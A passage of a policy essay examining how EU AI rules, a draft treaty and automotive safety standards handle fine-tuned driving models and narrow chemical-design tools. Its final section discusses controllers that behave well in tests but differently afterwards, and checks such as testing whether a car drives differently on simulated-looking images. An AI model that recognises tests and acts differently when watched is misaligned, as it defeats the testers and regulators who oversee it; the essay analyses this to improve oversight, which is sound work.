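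Suppose a carmaker takes a general model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it for driving with another 3 × 10²³. In the EU, the original developer has to assess the model's systemic risks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The carmaker has used 1%, so those duties stay with the original developer, which may never see the finished controller.

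Vehicle inspectors will examine the car, but the UN group hasn't yet given them guidance on auditing its AI. They may know how well the car brakes without knowing what else its AI can do. Fine-tuning a general model can change how it behaves outside the task it was tuned for, so the original developer's test results might no longer apply. That would matter more if the model also answered passengers' questions or contacted other computers.

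The draft treaty would have the opposite problem, because the carmaker's fine-tuning exceeds the treaty's limit of 10²³ operations for further training and would need an exception. But if officials granted one simply because the model was for a car, a company could develop a more capable general model and claim it was for driving. Officials would have to check what the model could do outside the car.

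### A narrow model with a catastrophic misuse

The schemes also have trouble with a narrow design tool that could help someone make a weapon. Car standards don't offer a model for such tools, because ISO 21448 excludes use intended to cause harm. That exclusion is reasonable for a car, since a malicious driver can already do a lot of damage with an ordinary one, but it would leave out the main danger of a tool that designs toxic molecules.

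The laboratories' frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, but they bind only the companies that wrote them. The model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules came from a small drug-discovery firm. The EU's duties for general-purpose models probably wouldn't apply to such a tool, which does one kind of task and almost certainly took far less than 10²⁵ operations to train. Even the American threshold for biology probably wouldn't have covered it, partly because the model was too small and partly because it worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences.

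A better trigger would be the worst thing a skilled user could design with the tool. This is harder to measure than compute, and testing for it could produce dangerous information. Regulators could still ask developers of chemical and biological tools to assess this before publishing a network.

### Deception in the car standards

Car engineers search for hazards systematically. In the lane-centering study, analysts checked 24 functions of the system against seven guide phrases, such as "more than intended", "intermittent" and "incorrect direction". They found 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. None of the phrases describes a function that works properly during a test but behaves differently afterwards.

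ISO 21448 has a similar omission. Its table of hazard causes assigns electronic faults to one standard, weak algorithms to another and attacks by hackers to a third, but has no entry for a controller that misleads its testers. An engineer could treat such a controller as having a weakness that driving on real roads triggers. Engineers usually look for such weaknesses by testing more, but extra tests reveal little if the controller can recognise them.

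This omission matters less than it would in a policy for general systems, because a controller trained only on driving seems to lack most of what deceptive alignment requires. The UN regulation also provides some protection without mentioning deception. Manufacturers will have to record how their cars behave on the road and report dangerous incidents, so regulators can compare that behaviour with what they saw before approval. A similar comparison exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

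For a controller built on a general model, a developer could reasonably want a more direct check, such as testing whether the car drives differently when its camera images look simulated. UL 4600 allows for such additions, since its lists are deliberately incomplete and design teams are supposed to add whatever else matters for their product.
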